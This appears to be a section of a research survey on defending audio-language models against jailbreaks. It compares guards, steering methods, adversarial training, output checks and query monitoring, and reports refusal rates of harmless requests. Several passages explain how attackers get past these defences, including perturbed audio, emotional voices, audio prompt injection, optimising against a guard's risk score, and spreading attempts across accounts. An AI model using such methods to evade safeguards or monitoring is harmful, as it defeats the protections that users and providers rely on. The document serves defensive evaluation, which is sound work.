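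AudioGuard averaged 87.1% accuracy across seven test sets, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 (2025), and took less than half as long. AudioGuard did better where a correct answer required identifying the voice as well as judging the words. On its main speech test, the two systems judged the words about equally well (93.6% and 93.4%), but AudioGuard identified the voice correctly 83.2% of the time and Gemini 3 only 35.7%.

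AudioGuard also has no category for computed perturbations. It classified most of the AdvWave recordings correctly, but its text model could have done this from the words alone, since those recordings contain an audible harmful request. A recording with a harmless transcript, like those in the AUDIOJAILBREAK study, might pass both parts of AudioGuard.

The defence's accuracy depends heavily on its thresholds. With every threshold at 0.5, average accuracy on AudioSafetyBench, the study's own benchmark, was 86.6%. It fell to 35.8% at 0.1, probably because of false alarms, and to 40.4% at 0.9, where the rules would miss more real problems. Kang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which counts missed attacks and false alarms equally. They could also have reported a benign refusal rate, because the English part of the benchmark has 4,275 harmless recordings chosen to resemble unsafe ones.

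### Accents, languages and emotional voices

There is good reason to suspect that guards refuse some voices more often than others, but little direct evidence. In the one safe clip that VoiceSHIELD wrongly flagged, a speaker had a non-native accent and two people talked at once. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of the accents in the training clips. The false alarm rate for non-native speakers would be 5% if they appeared in 20 of the 647 safe clips, but 0.3% if they appeared in 300.

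AudioGuard's text model scored higher in English than in any of the 16 other languages tested. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed harmful content and false alarms, was 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French and 0.562 in Hindi. A lower score can come from either kind of error, so Hindi speakers might get more unnecessary refusals or be more exposed to harmful content than English speakers.

Emotional voices are especially difficult to screen because the same cue can indicate an attack or an emergency. Panicked speech was the most effective delivery in Qian and Li's tests on Qwen2-Audio. A guard that blocked it would stop some attacks but also turn away frightened people who need help. AudioGuard's sound classifier includes distress among its harmful sounds. An operator can send such recordings to a human reviewer instead of blocking them, which seems much better for a service that people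 may call when they are in danger.

Feng and colleagues measured benign refusals in only one voice, a neutral middle-aged man speaking English at normal speed, so their results do not show whether refusal rates differ between voices. Testing this requires comparing refusals of the same harmless requests in different voices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 2,300 independent recordings per group. They should also record whether the model understood each request, since an irrelevant answer serves a user no better than a refusal.

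### Changing the sound before it reaches the model

Computed perturbations depend on many tiny changes working together. SpeechGuard (2024) disrupts them by adding random noise to the recording. This requires no retraining and no knowledge of the attack, but it makes ordinary speech harder to process. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) say in *SPIRIT* that the loss of performance is unavoidable.

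Adding noise seems a poor defence against attacks that need no precise perturbation, such as an expressive voice, which still sounds expressive with a little noise added. In the older models that Yang and Qu's team tested, noise even increased harmful answers to written questions. Random noise also differs on every attempt, so someone can get new variants of a recording just by resubmitting it.

ALMGuard (2025) makes a more targeted change. Feng and colleagues describe adding a computed signal to selected frequency bands to activate the model's own safety behaviour while leaving the words mostly intact. The signal is roughly an adversarial perturbation used to defend the model. According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the model relies on these bands more for safety judgments than for understanding speech, but the survey describes the defence as masking or monitoring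 the bands. ALMGuard gave no protection in the one independent comparison below.

### Changing internal states

SPIRIT identifies the neurons (single units inside the network) whose activity changes most when a perturbation is added to a recording. It then alters the most sensitive 0.1% to 20% of neurons while the model runs. It can replace their values with those from a cleaner copy of the recording, add a constant to their values, or switch them off. Since a real service has no untouched original, it would have to make the cleaner copy with noise-removal software.

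Djanibekov and colleagues first attacked 246 spoken requests with perturbations and succeeded 79.47% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.69% on LLaMA-Omni (both 2024). They report that the defences improved robustness by up to 99% (the best result, not the average) with a negligible effect on usefulness. They also define success narrowly, as an answer that matches the attacker's target response. This may explain why plain speech succeeded 0% of the time on LLaMA-Omni here but 58.9% of the time in Peng and colleagues' benchmark. A defence that only changed how the answer began could look better by this measure than to a judge who read the whole answer.

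SARSteer adds a refusal direction to the model's states as it writes each word. Lin and colleagues compute the direction $v$ from written prompts, with and without refusal text. They then remove the parts of $v$ that lie along the main directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ in which harmless requests vary:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(v\cdot u_i)\,u_i, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v'$$

where $h$ is the model's state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The subtraction is meant to leave harmless requests alone while still pushing harmful ones towards refusal.

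They computed the directions from written prompts because directions computed from speech had made attacks more successful. They blame the way audio-language models represent speech, but one of the two directions they tried may have failed for a simpler reason. It pointed from harmful requests to safe ones, so adding it may have made the model treat harmful requests as safe. Foo and Lee's experiments support this, since removing the difference between harmful and harmless requests weakened refusal. But this explanation cannot account for the other direction, which pointed from compliance to refusal and also failed.

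*AEGIS*, from September 2026, intervenes only when it detects a risk. Its starting point is that a simple classifier can often distinguish a successful jailbreak from a harmless request by the model's middle layers, even though the model doesn't go on to refuse. A small network reads the state at a middle layer and produces a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, small trained components in the later layers change the state by

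$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, B(A(h))$$

where $A$ and $B$ are trained matrices. The system increases $\alpha$ until the model meets a set criterion for refusing. The original weights stay the same.

Across six models and three benchmarks, this defence reduced unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%. When training left out the benchmark used for the test, the rate was 2.6%. Refusals of harmless requests from XSTest, which are designed to resemble harmful ones, rose by 6.3 percentage points on average. On Voxtral Small they more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%, though the paper calls the average increase marginal. The risk score seems to limit the increase. On Qwen2-Audio, applying the changes to every request raised refusals by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 when the system applied them selectively.

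The study also compared several defences on Qwen2-Audio. The first three results columns show the share of unsafe answers, and the last shows the change in refusals of harmless requests.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench dialogues | Added refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| Defensive prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | +12.0 points |
| Whisper transcript | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | +1.4 points |
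| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | +12.0 points |
| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.6 points |
| AEGIS, benchmark left out of training | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 points |

AEGIS did best on all three benchmarks, but its developers ran the comparison and retrained the competing methods on their own data. SARSteer's 41.6-point increase in refusals is hard to reconcile with its developers' claim that it preserves harmless answers, though a different strength setting might explain this. The transcript result is useful because the method is simple. The method nearly eliminated the dialogue attacks but almost doubled the success of the JALMBench attacks, perhaps because Whisper made its multilingual requests easier to understand.

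The test of AEGIS on harmless requests may be too easy, because it used single spoken requests, while the dialogue attacks used conversations between several speakers. If the risk score partly reflects the multi-speaker format, AEGIS could refuse harmless questions about recorded meetings, and the reported refusal rate would not capture this. Testing AEGIS on harmless dialogues would show whether it happens.

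All three methods need access to the model's internal states. A company that rents a closed model from another developer cannot add them.

### Further training

Developers can also train the whole model to refuse attacks. Adversarial training puts an attacker's search inside the training process:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \big[-\log P_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x_i+\delta)\big]$$

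For each harmful recording $x_i$, the inner search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes refusal least likely. Training then changes the weights $\theta$ to make the model refuse anyway. Each training step includes an attack, so the process takes much more computation than ordinary training. It mainly protects against perturbations within the limit $\epsilon$, so an attacker could still succeed by changing the voice or language.

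Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexos and others that used this method on a small speech model and found that it made the model safer than standard safety training did. Another method, SEA (2025), generates artificial internal representations of harmful inputs, so developers don't have to collect harmful recordings. Both methods also need harmless examples, or the model may learn to refuse harmless requests.

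RRS (2025) is designed to avoid unnecessary refusals by adjusting how the model represents harmful and harmless requests. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* reports that it reduces them. In the AEGIS comparison, however, RRS raised the refusal rate on Qwen2-Audio by 11.3 percentage points and increased unsafe answers on JALMBench from 16.70% to 26.32%. The different training data may be responsible, but the result suggests that the benefit depends on how developers apply the method.

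### Checking the answer

An output check examines the model's answer before the user receives it. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how the attack worked, because instructions for making a weapon look the same whether the model gave them in response to panicked speech, a fictional story or an audio perturbation.

Judge models in attack studies already check answers for harmful content, so their speed gives some idea of the delay a similar check would add to a product. Feng and colleagues' judge took about 0.7 seconds per answer for plain harmful requests and 1.3 seconds for requests with narrative framing. Users would notice this delay in a spoken conversation. A product could start speaking before the check finishes, but the user might then hear the start of a harmful answer.

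Output checks make the same errors as judges. A strict check blocks legitimate answers about sensitive subjects, while a loose one misses answers that partly help with a harmful request. If a developer uses Llama Guard 3 both to filter answers and to measure safety, the measured attack success rate will fall to nearly zero, regardless of how many harmful answers the classifier misses. The test therefore needs a different judge or human readers.

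Some successful attacks produce answers that look harmless. If someone asks whether a recording is suitable for a child, a wrong "yes" looks harmless to anyone who hasn't heard the recording. In an audio prompt injection, the output may be an ordinary email to the wrong person. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to check its own answers for signs of AudioHijack, it caught only 28% of the attacks. Asking the user to confirm each email or payment is probably a better safeguard, though it adds a step for everyone.

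### Attackers who search again

Most tests of these defences play a fixed set of attack recordings to the defended system. This measures whether the defence stops those recordings, but an attacker who is refused will search for new ones.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 sounds, 50 of which work on an undefended model. After the developer adds a defence, only 2 of those 50 still work, so a test with the old recordings shows a 96% reduction. But the defence has also changed how the model responds to the other 950 sounds, and 10 of them now work. An attacker who tries all 1,000 sounds in random order needs about 20 attempts on average to find one that works on the undefended model and about 77 on the defended one. The defence has made the search about four times as long, which is useful but a much smaller improvement than the test with the old recordings suggests.

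An attacker using random search can get past a guard that misses some attacks by trying repeatedly. If the guard independently blocks a share $c$ of otherwise successful attempts, the attacker needs about $1/(1-c)$ times as many attempts. A guard that blocks half of them doubles the number needed, and one that blocks 95% multiplies it by 20. In practice the guard's errors are seldom independent. For example, if it rarely recognises harmful requests in a certain language, an attacker can use that language for every attempt.

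With a copy of the defence, an attacker can search more efficiently. They can add the guard's risk score $D$ to the loss from a gradient search and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) + \lambda D(x+\delta)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much the search favours sounds that the guard rates as safe. Against a defence that adds random noise, they can average the loss over many samples of noise, much as AUDIOJAILBREAK averaged over simulated rooms.

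The survey's searches were a partial test of this kind. They tried 20 candidates on each defended system but did not use the guard's verdicts to choose the next candidate. Feng and colleagues call for future defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, and the AEGIS paper acknowledges that AEGIS has not been. Its low rates on benchmarks left out of training show that it generalises to other existing attacks, but not that it would withstand an attack designed to keep its risk score low.

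A convincing adaptive test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and runs a new search against the complete system, with every guard and filter on. The testers should first confirm that the attack works without the defence, because otherwise a failure might reflect a poor attack. They should report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts and have a separate judge score the final answers. They also need to measure how often the system refuses harmless requests at the same thresholds. Otherwise, a developer could report protection from a strict setting and usability from a loose one.

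### Monitoring repeated queries

A provider can detect some searches from the pattern of requests. A Best-of-N attack may submit the same request thousands of times with different edits. The edits seldom change the words much, so the provider can transcribe each request, group those with similar meanings and count how many the model refused.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. If the provider suspends an account after refusing 10 similar requests, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%. An attacker with 50 accounts could still make 500 attempts and succeed 99% of the time, unless the provider compares requests across accounts. To do that, the provider has to store and analyse more of what ordinary users say.

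Monitoring should work well against the acoustic interference attack in its published form, even though it needs only about 12 queries per request, because the attack sends the same written text each time and changes only the sound. Attacks that reword the request are harder to group. ARENA writes a harmless-looking question and puts the harmful context in the audio, so a monitor would have to compare queries by the combined meaning of their text and audio.

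Ordinary users also repeat requests, especially when a system misunderstands them. GPT-realtime-2 misunderstood non-native English speakers more often than native ones, so a limit on all repeated requests would probably affect non-native speakers more. Counting only refused requests would avoid much of this problem, but it would still penalise someone who rephrases a legitimate medical question after an unnecessary refusal. Slowing down further attempts or sending them to a stricter check would do less harm than suspending the account.

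Query limits cannot stop an attacker who tests thousands of sounds on a private copy of an open model and submits only a successful one to the product, as the AudioHijack team did. In an injection, the recording may also come from the victim's account, as a single upload with no suspicious history. The provider could search many accounts for known attack sounds, but only after discovering them, and an attacker can prepare a different sound for each target.

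The tests described here give little evidence of how well commercial products combine these defences. Feng and colleagues tested only open models and warn that the safety systems around commercial ones may behave quite differently. Developers could provide this evidence by reporting, for every voice model, how often it refuses the same harmful and harmless requests in text and speech, across languages and accents, with the product's filters switched on. Few of the models in Savoldi and colleagues' review came with any safety evaluation beyond English, so reports this broad seem to be rare.
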